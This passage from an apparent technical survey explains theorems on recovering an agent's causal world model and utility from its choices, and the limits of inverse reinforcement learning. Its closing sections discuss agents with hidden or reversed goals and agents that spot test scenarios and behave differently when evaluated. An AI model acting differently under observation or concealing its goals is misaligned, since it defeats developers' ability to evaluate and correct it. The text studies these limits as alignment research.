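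Theorem 2 relaxes this to agents whose regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift in $\Sigma$. Their policies determine an approximate model with probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

$$\big|P'(v_i \mid \mathbf{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathbf{pa}_i)\big| \le \gamma(\delta), \qquad \gamma(0) = 0,$$

where $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small compared with the best achievable utility. The approximate graph contains no false arrows. It may lack some true ones, but only those whose effects are about as small as the regret.

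### Proof by switch points

In the treatment example, the observer had to know two of the probabilities in advance. The proof removes this requirement by mixing the intervention under study with one whose result the observer can calculate from the utility alone.

Suppose that there are two decisions and that the agent chooses $d_1$ under an intervention $\sigma$. Let $\Delta$ be the unknown amount by which $d_1$ beats $d_2$ in expected utility. Since $d_1$ is not best in every possible state, the observer can find some state $x'$ in which $d_2$ is better, by a known margin $g = U(d_2, x') - U(d_1, x')$. The observer then applies $\sigma$ with probability $q$ and otherwise forces the environment into the state $x'$. The agent knows $q$ but not which of the two happened. The advantage of $d_1$ is now $q\Delta - (1-q)g$, so the agent switches at the value $q^*$ that makes this zero, and

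$$\Delta = g\,\frac{1-q^*}{q^*}.$$

In the treatment example, let $\sigma$ set $H=1$ and ensure that B would fail. The agent chooses A, and the advantage of A equals the unknown $p$. Let $x'$ be the state in which A would fail and B would work, so that $g = 1$. The agent switches at $q^* = 0.556$, so this time the observer can calculate $p = 0.444/0.556 = 0.8$ without knowing any other probability.

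Repeating the procedure with $H=0$ gives 0.2. Because the two results differ, $H$ must causally affect whether A would work. If $H$ were only a symptom, like a rash that tends to appear in patients who respond to A, setting $H$ by hand would not have changed the switch point. An agent that had learned only the correlation between the rash and the treatment's success would switch at the wrong point.

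For larger graphs, the observer works backwards from the utility, starting with its direct causes and then moving to the causes of those causes. Each step uses the probabilities found in earlier steps. To find how one variable depends on its parents, the observer fixes the other variables outside the path to the utility. If a variable has more than two values, the observer uses a local intervention to merge them into two groups, so that each equation has only one unknown. Some variables, such as a test result that gives a clue about $H$, matter to the utility only because the agent sees them. For these, the observer masks the agent's other inputs and studies how it responds to the one that remains.

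An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. In the original example, an agent with a regret of at most 0.03 may switch anywhere between $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\alpha = 0.55$. The observer's estimate of $p$ then falls between about 0.75 and 0.87, so the error is roughly twice the regret.

The agent's decisions, which are all the observer records, together determine the causal relations among variables that the agent never sees. This result is stronger than one might expect, because an agent could apparently make good decisions by knowing only how each intervention changes the expected utility.

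### What fails without each assumption

Every equation in the proof contains the utility, so the observer has to know it. Without it, a switch at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives one equation with at least two unknowns, the probability that the treatment works and the value the agent puts on success. The utility also has to stay the same across interventions, or each new equation would add a new unknown. Richens and Everitt's shifts change the environment but not the task.

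The proof can use the same probabilities for both decisions because the decision must not alter the environment. If choosing treatment A could change $H$, the expected utilities of A and B would come from two different distributions, and a switch point would no longer isolate one unknown. This condition holds for tasks such as classifying images, but it rules out most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the world. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the condition, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) does so. It is intended for cases such as a factory robot that moves around, handles tools and transforms products. Its algorithm extracts causal knowledge from optimal policies and can also use causal facts the observer already knows.

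If one policy were best in every environment, an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment. Suppose a third treatment always works. An optimal agent chooses it every time, so we can't infer anything about A or B from its choices. One policy is also best in every environment when the agent can see everything that affects its score, as the weather reporter can while its gauge works. The theorems therefore require the best policy to depend on the environment's probabilities.

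"Almost all" diagrams excludes those with exact coincidences. Richens and Everitt mention a variable that changes the spread of another variable but not its average, in a task where only the average affects expected utility. Changing the first variable then never changes the best policy. If we drew an environment's probabilities at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of such a coincidence would be zero. Near coincidences matter more in practice, because when an agent has some regret, its choices may also fail to reveal small effects.

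The most demanding assumption is the size of $\Sigma$. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leave it alone, fix it at 0, fix it at 1, or swap the values. With 20 such variables there are about a trillion combinations, even before any masking or mixing. Mixtures can produce every possible probability distribution over the environment, including absurd ones. An observer who could watch the agent only at $\alpha = 0.7$ would see it choose A and learn only that A is better than B there. Without masking, they might never learn about the variables that matter only as clues. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts still reveals part of the causal model, but the theorems don't specify which part.

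The observer also tells the agent which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the agent's task easier. An agent that can cope with unannounced shifts can cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it needs at least as much knowledge as one that relies on the announcement. Without the announcement, low regret may be impossible. If $\alpha$ might be 0 or 1 and the agent can't find out which, it has to behave the same way in both cases, so its regret will be at least 0.15 in one of them, however good its model is.

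Finally, the regret has to be low enough to rule out ignorance. When only $\alpha$ varies, an agent that chooses treatments by tossing a coin never has a regret above 0.15. If we could guarantee only that an agent's regret was at most 0.15, we couldn't conclude that it knew anything about treatment A.

The observer also needs a list of the environment's variables that includes every common cause of any two variables on the list. The agent does not need to observe most of these variables.

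Richens and Everitt tested the procedure in 1,000 environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The probabilities, the direction of causation and the utility were random. The simulated agent chose the better decision unless the worse one was within its regret bound, in which case it chose at random. When the bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure found the correct direction of causation in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the procedure tolerates fairly large errors, at least when the environment is very small and the errors are random. A trained agent's errors are more likely to be systematic. The experiment also couldn't test whether training produces such agents, because the researchers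 calculated each agent's best decisions from the true model.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Few developers could test an agent under every mixture of interventions. A more natural test keeps the environment fixed and gives the agent different tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for this case in *General agents contain world models*.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals chain up to $n$ of these in order, and may offer the agent a choice between several chains. The number $n$ is the goal's *depth*. The agent's policy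 takes in a goal along with the history so far and returns one action, with no randomness. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its policy then determines estimates $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with

$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if the true probability is 0.3 and the agent's success rate can fall short of the best possible by 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. If the agent can fall short by 90 per cent, the error is still at most 0.02 at depth 10,001. So an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must still have learned the environment's probabilities quite accurately, provided that it never falls short by more than the allowed amount on any of them.

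The observer extracts these numbers by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3. The observer asks it to press a green or a red button, then push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. If the robot pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. An optimal robot therefore presses red when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2, and green when $k$ is 3 or more. From the switch at 3, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the switch would come at 30 and narrow the range to 0.296 to 0.306.

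The proof uses only a small set of such bets, so the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour and then extracted their world models. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of these models. Even so, their average error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the depth at which the agent did well on average.

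Long-term goals are essential to the result. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only its next step while its policy places no limits on the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. The world model can also miss rare events, because an error of 0.01 hardly matters for a probability of 0.3 but could hide an accident with a probability of 0.001.

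An agent that can handle new goals needs less causal knowledge than one that can handle new environments. Suppose each state consists of two features that change together, such as the temperature and pressure in a tank. To plan in an unchanged environment, the agent needs to know how its actions affect the pair, but not which feature causes the other. It would need to know this if someone intervened on one of the two.

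Three papers from 2026 loosen the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to act at random, as long as $\delta$ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because the probabilities of the two sides of each bet add up to 1, so an agent that picks a side by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best agent. Below the limit, an agent that randomises must still learn its environment, although the model extracted from it is less accurate than one from a deterministic agent of the same quality.

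Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of low regret on every bet with low regret on average, written $\bar\delta$. An agent can then lose badly on some bets, but it can't often choose the wrong side of a lopsided one. If we count a bet as lopsided when one side has a probability of at least 0.75, the average error in the extracted probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{n}} + 1.5\,\bar\delta + O(1/n).$$

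Here $n$ is the number of attempts in each bet. Longer bets shrink the first term but not the second, so an agent that is bad at a few things may have a poor model of those things no matter how far ahead it can plan.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment. Simple bets on whether something will happen are not enough here, because two environments with different probabilities can have the same best bets. The observer can instead offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance until the agent switches. The agent also needs a memory. Two corridors might look identical, though turning left leads to a charger in one and a staircase in the other. A robot whose memory is the same in both has to make the same bet in both, and will be wrong in one of them. To keep its average regret low, the robot must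 therefore have a memory that distinguishes the corridors, provided that the tests include bets on where the left turn leads. If no test depends on a distinction, the proof does not require the agent to make it.

An agent with only one goal reveals much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and an observer who at first regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. The agent has no memory, sees the current state, and maximises a known reward that depends on the state. There are $m^n$ policies for such an agent. Harwood and colleagues proved that each of them is the unique best policy in an equal share of the possible environments, apart from a negligible set of ties. Seeing which policy is optimal therefore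 gives the observer exactly

$$I(\text{environment};\,\text{policy}) = n \log_2 m \text{ bits}.$$

This holds for every reward that isn't the same in all states. With 20 states and 5 actions, the information comes to about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that performs perfectly on one goal may therefore know very little about its environment. The theorems showing that a whole model can be recovered apply to agents that succeed across many shifts or many goals.

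### Whether the agent has the model inside it

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. They prove that the agent's policies contain the same information as the model, but not that the agent represents that information in any usable form.

If a hospital replaced the treatment agent with a printed table listing the best treatment for every value of $\alpha$, an observer could extract the 0.8 from the table as easily as from the agent. But the table would contain no representation of patients or of how well treatments work, and nobody would use the number 0.8 when looking up a treatment. The information would be in the table because whoever wrote it knew the number or had tried the treatments on a great many patients.

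The best argument that an agent contains a world model is that no network could store separate answers for a trillion combinations of interventions, let alone all their mixtures. It would have to work the answers out from something more compact, and a model of the environment's mechanisms is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it goes beyond what the theorems prove, and it applies only to agents that actually handle that many cases.

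Another difficulty is that the formal set-up specifies which policy the agent ends up with after each shift, but not how it gets there. An agent could meet the theorems' conditions by learning from scratch, through trial and error, after every shift. Its final policies would then determine a causal model that it did not have when the shift occurred. Richens and Everitt therefore limit their claim about agents to those that adapt without retraining, using only what they already know and the description of the shift. Many AI agents fall between these two cases, because they can run a few experiments before committing to a policy.

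Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has an internal model. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions that could not have occurred in training, which is evidence that the network uses the representation. However, the representation describes the current state of the board, and the theorems concern how an environment changes.

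We can also underestimate an agent by looking only at its behaviour. If it has an excellent model but plans badly, its regret will be high and the theorems won't apply. Richens and colleagues suggest a variation for recovering the agent's own beliefs, whether or not they are true. We assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same algorithm then returns that model, just as the observer got 0.6 from the agent that believed 0.6. Only success in the real environment shows that the internal world model matches the objective one.

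### The theorems take the utility as given

All of these proofs assume an agent that performs well on a utility, or a set of goals, that the observer already knows, so they can't show that the agent pursues that utility or those goals.

A second treatment agent, which wants the treatment to fail, chooses A when $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and B when it is above, the reverse of the first agent. An observer who knows what this agent wants can recover the same 0.8 from its switch point. Both agents have an accurate model of the treatments, so we can't tell them apart by the accuracy of their models. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model can be used to pursue any utility over its variables.

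Developers can easily tell the two agents apart wherever they can watch which treatment each one chooses, but they can't watch an agent under every shift in $\Sigma$. Suppose that an agent does well by the objective utility in training, and does well by some utility across all of $\Sigma$. Theorem 2 then applies to that second utility, whether or not it is the objective one, and implies that the agent has an accurate model of everything that affects that utility.

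The theorem about general agents has the same limitation. By definition, its agent pursues whatever goal it is given, so developers can't use the theorem to find out whether their own system will keep pursuing the goals they give it.

Harwood and colleagues show that, for every reward that varies between states, each possible policy is optimal in the same share of environments. An observer who knows the reward but nothing about the environment therefore gains $n \log_2 m$ bits about the environment from seeing the optimal policy. If the observer knows neither, every such reward makes the observed policy equally likely, so the policy on its own provides no evidence about which of these rewards the agent maximises.

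## Whether behaviour can reveal beliefs and utility separately

An observer who knows an agent's utility can infer its beliefs from the points at which it switches between options. But the developers of a trained system may know neither its beliefs nor its utility. In that case, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of world model and goal, so an observer cannot recover both without further assumptions. How much the observer can learn depends on what they assume and what they can control.

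### Trading probability against value

An agent that maximises expected utility weighs each state by its probability times the value of what happens there. Its choices reveal these products, but not the two factors. Let $P(s)$ be the probability that the agent gives to state $s$, and let $u(x_s, s)$ be the value it places on getting outcome $x_s$ in that state. For any other probabilities $Q$ that are positive in the same states,

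$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(x_s, s) \;=\; \sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,u(x_s, s)\right].$$

An agent with beliefs $Q$ and the utility in square brackets therefore ranks every option exactly as the original agent does.

Suppose an agent considers two states equally likely and values a dollar at 1 unit of utility in either state. A second agent gives the states probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and values a dollar at 0.625 units in the first state and 2.5 in the second. For both agents, the probability of each state multiplied by the value of a dollar in it is 0.5 ($0.5 \times 1$ for the first agent, $0.8 \times 0.625$ and $0.2 \times 2.5$ for the second), so they would accept and refuse the same bets.

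*State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, describes a natural way for a utility like the second agent's to arise. The states in their example are different exchange rates between two currencies. Suppose that a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 400 in the other. An agent that counts its wealth in yen then values a dollar four times as much in the second state, the same ratio as between the second agent's utilities of 2.5 and 0.625. So an agent that counts in dollars and thinks the states equally likely makes the same choices as one that counts in yen and has beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2. The beliefs we infer from these choices therefore depend on whether we apply Savage's assumption, that an outcome is worth the same in every state, to dollars or to yen.

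Economists ran into this problem in the study of insurance, because money may be worth more or less to someone who has lost their health. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, report that Kenneth Arrow thought it impossible to separate tastes from beliefs uniquely in such cases. They try to do so by using a second kind of preference. In their example, a football fan chooses between watching a match in an open stadium and watching it on television, without knowing whether it will rain. The chance of rain is the same for both options. Karni and Schmeidler also ask the fan to compare outcomes in different weather, such as sitting in the stadium in the rain and sitting at home in sunshine. The probabilities in these comparisons are stipulated, so the fan's answers reveal $u(x,s)$ separately from the fan's beliefs about the weather.

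The fan's ordinary choices reveal a different function, $w(x,s)$, which mixes value with belief. If the two sets of preferences agree within each kind of weather, then with a suitable choice of zero points $w(x,s) = c(s)\,u(x,s)$ for some number $c(s)$, and the fan's beliefs are

$$p(s) = \frac{c(s)}{\sum_t c(t)}.$$

Karni and Schmeidler prove that these beliefs are unique if the fan prefers some outcomes to others in every state. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* confirms this and compares the probabilities with those from a standard theorem that assumes an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state. The two sets of probabilities can differ even when the agent's preferences satisfy that assumption, and the paper argues that in that case Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities are the agent's real beliefs.

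The method's weakness is that it relies on the fan's answers to hypothetical questions, because nobody can choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler reply that people sometimes do choose between different probabilities. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in a storm and goes by land changes their own chance of dying. We can easily ask a language model hypothetical questions, but Zhou and Ackerman's essay competition suggests that its answers may not show what it will work for.

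### The two treatments again

The agent that cared only about cures switched from treatment B to A when the probability $\alpha$ of the genetic variant reached 0.5, which revealed that it gave A a 0.8 chance of working in patients with the variant. Now suppose that the agent also dislikes treatment A by 0.06, perhaps because A is expensive. It switches when

$$0.8\alpha + 0.2(1-\alpha) - 0.06 = 0.5,$$

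which gives $\alpha = 0.6$. An observer who still assumes that it cares only about cures solves $0.6p + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.5$ and gets $p = 0.7$, although the agent believes 0.8.

Trying more values of $\alpha$ wouldn't expose the mistake. The advantage of A is $0.6(\alpha - 0.6)$ for the real agent and $0.5(\alpha - 0.6)$ for the agent the observer has in mind. Both are positive when $\alpha$ is above 0.6 and negative when it is below, so the two agents always choose the same treatment. Any belief $p$ and dislike $c$ with $0.6p - c = 0.42$ would fit the observed choices. The agent might be certain that A works and dislike it by 0.18, or give it a 0.5 chance of working and like it by 0.12.

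The observer's error is small here because the agent still does well by the utility the observer assumed. If only cures count, its regret never exceeds 0.06, because it chooses the worse treatment only when $\alpha$ is between 0.5 and 0.6. Richens and Everitt's theorem allows for an error of this size. So if developers could confirm that an agent has low regret under every shift, measured by the objective utility, a slightly different internal utility would barely distort the beliefs they inferred. Without that check, the dislike could be large, and the inferred beliefs could be far from the agent's real ones.

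### When the agent believes the stated chances

An observer can also learn the utility first, by supplying the beliefs. Suppose they can set the chance that each treatment works, perhaps in a simulated clinic, and the agent believes what they tell it about these chances. They fix the chance for treatment B at 0.5 and raise the chance for A. The agent switches to A at 0.56, so it dislikes A by 0.06 of the value of a cure. The observer then returns to the patients with the genetic variant and includes this dislike in the equation, which becomes $0.6p + 0.08 - 0.06 = 0.5$ and gives the correct belief of 0.8.

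The method works for any two options $d_1$ and $d_2$ and any finite list of states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that covers everything the agent's utility $\tilde{U}$ depends on. Define the utility difference in each state as

$$D(x) = \tilde{U}(d_1, x) - \tilde{U}(d_2, x).$$

If the observer sets the probability of each state to $q(x)$, the agent chooses $d_1$ when $\sum_x q(x)D(x)$ is positive and $d_2$ when it is negative. Each choice of probabilities is a point with $k$ coordinates. The points where the agent is indifferent lie on a hyperplane through the origin, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The vector $(D(x_1), \dots, D(x_k))$ is perpendicular to this hyperplane.

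If each option is better in at least one state, the hyperplane cuts through the set of possible probabilities, and the observer can find enough switch points to locate it. $D$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and the side on which the agent chooses $d_1$ shows which way $D$ points. The observer therefore knows $D$ up to a positive factor.

In practice, they can mix two states at a time. Suppose that $d_1$ is better in state $x$ and $d_2$ is better in state $y$. The observer gives $x$ a probability of $t$ and $y$ a probability of $1-t$, and finds the value $t^*$ at which the agent switches. Then

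$$\frac{D(x)}{D(y)} = -\frac{1-t^*}{t^*}.$$

The treatment example has four states: only A would work, only B would, both would, or neither would. The observer mixes the first state with each of the others in turn. When the alternative is that only B would work, the agent switches to A once the probability that only A would work reaches 0.53. In the other two mixtures, it switches at 0.06. The three switching probabilities determine the utility differences between A and B in the four states, which are 0.94, −1.06, −0.06 and −0.06 up to a factor. If the agent cared only about cures, it would switch at 0.5 in the first mixture and choose A at any probability above 0 in the other two.

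This derivation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility without errors. As in Richens and Everitt's proof, the agent's choice must not affect the state, its utility must not change when the observer changes the probabilities, and neither option may be better in every state. If the utility depends on something missing from the list of states, the equations again contain the agent's unknown beliefs about it. Even when all the conditions hold, the observer learns only the differences in utility between options, and so can't detect a bonus that is the same for both, such as the weather reporter's bonus for sunshine.

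The agent also has to believe the observer, which is the hardest condition to check. Suppose an agent cares only about cures but suspects that the observer overstates A's chances by 0.06. It too would switch at 0.56, so the observer could not tell its distrust from a dislike of treatment A. An agent has some reason for such distrust if it knows that developers often invent scenarios to test it.

### Inferring a reward when the environment is known

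*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually when the observer and the agent both know how the environment works. Richens and colleagues place it alongside two related problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own theorem is about finding the world model from a policy and a goal.

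Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed early methods for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If a policy is optimal, the action it takes in each state must lead to at least as much future reward as any other action would. This gives inequalities the reward has to satisfy. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, as do many others. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable way to break the tie, but the agent's real reward may not have this property.

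Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study exactly how much each kind of data leaves open. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward into observations. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of this data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. That may not matter, depending on what we want to do with the reward. If we want to compute $g(R)$, such as an optimal policy in some environment, the data are sufficient when

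$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

Two ways of changing a reward are especially important. In both, $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step it has to wait. *Potential shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

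$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that $\Phi$ is 10 in a delivery robot's depot and 0 elsewhere. The robot now gets 9 extra points for entering the depot, loses 1 for each further step it stays there, and loses 10 for leaving. Added up along any route, with discounting, these extra terms cancel out except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the robot's starting state. The robot's choices can't affect that term, so its best policy is the same as before, even though someone who read the new reward function might conclude that the robot loves arriving at the depot and hates leaving it. The same argument shows that potential shaping never changes the best policy in any environment.

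The other change, *redistribution*, alters the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose that pressing a button opens the left or the right door with equal probability. A reward of 0.5 for either door has the same average as a reward of 10 for the left door and −9 for the right one. An agent would behave the same way under either reward. But if someone adjusts the button to open the left door 90 per cent of the time, the average stays at 0.5 under one reward and rises to 8.1 under the other. Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible transition to any number, which has no effect on behaviour until a shift makes the transition possible.

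An agent that makes certain kinds of mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfectly optimal agent does. Observing an optimal agent in one environment shows only which actions are best, so any reward that makes the same actions best will fit. But if an agent sometimes errs, makes worse errors less often, and we know the formula relating the two, then the frequency of each error shows how much worse it is for the agent than the best action. This narrows the possible rewards to those that differ only by potential shaping and redistribution.

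We can also ask an agent which of two courses of events it prefers, but two agents whose rewards rank all courses of events in the same order would give the same answers. For example, the delivery agent that values a parcel tomorrow at 0.3 would answer like one that values it at 0.6, as long as we didn't ask about gambles.

Another remedy is to observe the agent's optimal policies in many environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing the agent under all possible dynamics determines its reward except for scale and an added constant. If the reward may depend on transitions, potential shaping also remains undetermined, but none of these ambiguities affects the optimal policy. This helps in principle, but developers want to know an agent's utility so that they can predict its behaviour in environments where they have not observed it.

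### Agents of unknown rationality

All of these methods assume that we know how well the agent pursues its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They study humans, who depart from rationality systematically because of biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns rewards into policies, and assume that an observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely. The observer looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

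For any reward whatsoever, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner may simply ignore the reward and output $\pi$. More data can't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it usually isn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and identify three very simple pairs that fit any policy:

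- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

A realistic account of a person's values and biases would need a longer program than any of these. Reversing both parts of that account also gives a pair of about the same length. For example, the agent that chooses treatments well might want cures and plan competently, or want the treatments to fail and always choose the worst option by its own standards.

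The argument depends on the choice of programming language. One could invent a language that describes the realistic account in one character, but no one would call such a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about the person's values or planning, which observation can't supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

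This matters more for someone who wants to help the agent than for someone who wants to predict it. If we mistake a patient who wants to live for an incompetent one who wants to die, we will badly harm them while trying to help. But an agent that wants cures and plans well will make the same choices in every environment as one whose goal and planner are both reversed, so a developer who only wants to predict them can ignore the difference. For highly capable agents, we can also reasonably assume competent planning, which excludes the reversed pair. An agent with a reward of 1 for doing whatever its policy does also plans perfectly, so to exclude that reward we have to restrict what the utility may depend on, as with the fruit trader.

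### Predicting choices in a new environment

Bellot and colleagues derive exact conditions under which an observer can rule out some of an agent's future choices, even if they can't identify its world model. The observer has watched the agent in one environment, has seen how each of its decisions turns out there, and knows its utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is assumed to be *grounded* in this environment, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the true probabilities. It is *weakly predictable* after a shift in the environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer has to show that the agent would consider it suboptimal under every world model that fits the observations.

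Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure, $Z$, has two levels. In training, 40 per cent of patients have $Z=1$, and among them treatment 1 cures everyone and treatment 0 cures half. Among the rest, each treatment cures a third. The hospital then decides to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1. The AI will not necessarily choose treatment 1, because some hidden factor, such as fitness, may affect both blood pressure and recovery. In that case, the other 60 per cent might respond quite differently with $Z=1$.

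The observations tell us what the AI believes about the 40 per cent who would have had $Z=1$ anyway. They don't tell us what it believes about the others. It may expect treatment 1 to cure none of them or all of them, so its estimate of the overall cure rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. For treatment 0, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two such estimates the *preference gap*, written $\Delta$. Its lowest possible values are

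$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1 = -0.8.$$

Treatment 1 may seem to the AI up to 0.4 worse than the other treatment, or up to 0.8 better. Because each treatment could seem better to the AI, the observer can't rule out either, even though they know that the AI wants cures and that its beliefs about the training environment are perfectly accurate.

Their first theorem makes this comparison for any shift that fixes some variables at a value $z$. If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

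$$\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid z]\,P_{d^*}(z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

Here $P_d$ gives the probabilities observed in training under decision $d$. The left side is the lowest value the agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the highest it could expect from $d^*$. The medical AI would meet this condition if more than two-thirds of its training patients had $Z=1$ and the cure rates among those patients were unchanged. So an observer can predict the AI's choice only if the situation that the shift imposes on everyone was already common in training.

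The observer can tighten the bounds by watching the agent in several environments or by learning something about the causal structure. The bounds loosen if the agent's beliefs are only roughly accurate. When Bellot and colleagues allowed these beliefs to differ from the truth by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the minimum gaps fell to −0.55 and −0.88. The minimum gaps also fall if we know less about the shift. If 90 per cent of the new patients have $Z=1$ but nobody knows why, the gaps are guaranteed only to be at least −0.55 and −1. If the agent learns only that something about $Z$ has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision.

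An observer can't learn some of an agent's beliefs at all from its behaviour. Its behaviour can't show, for example, whether it believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that every pattern of behaviour is compatible with this belief.

So far, the observer has known the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has internalised its own notion of health, $Y^*$, in place of the measured outcome $Y$. If we assume nothing about how the two are related, $\Delta$ can take any value and we can't predict anything. Suppose, though, that whenever $Y$ indicates a healthy patient, $Y^*$ does too with a probability of at least 0.9. The minimum gaps for the medical AI are then at least

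$$0.9 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.64 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82.$$

These bounds are better than −1, but this assumption alone can never rule out a decision, because the formula subtracts 1 from a number that can't exceed 1, however high the agreement. The AI might count every patient as healthy and so be indifferent between the treatments. To rule one out, we also have to assume that the AI seldom counts a sick patient as healthy. Suppose it does so at most 10 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of training patients have $Z=1$. The AI must then value treatment 1 at 0.81 or more and treatment 0 at 0.595 or less, so we can predict that it will choose treatment 1.

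Developers can therefore make some predictions about new environments without knowing an agent's utility exactly, but they need a guarantee of how closely that utility agrees with the objective utility in training, in both directions. They can't get this guarantee from the agent's scores because of goal-environment ambiguity: two utilities may have the same optimal policies on every training distribution.

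### Tests that an agent can recognise

Developers can try to reduce this uncertainty by testing the agent in more situations, but it may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers an evaluator who observes an agent in a finite set of situations, where the agent may respond to any cue correlated with being evaluated. The paper proves that if two hypotheses about the agent's goals imply the same behaviour in all the evaluated situations and different behaviour elsewhere, no test restricted to those situations can distinguish them.

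The probability of any record of the test is a product of the evaluator's probabilities and the agent's. Both hypotheses imply the same values for these, so they assign every record the same probability. The theorem assumes most of its conclusion, since one of its premises is that two such hypotheses exist. It doesn't show that they are equally plausible, or that training is likely to produce an agent that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and does not claim that testing is useless.

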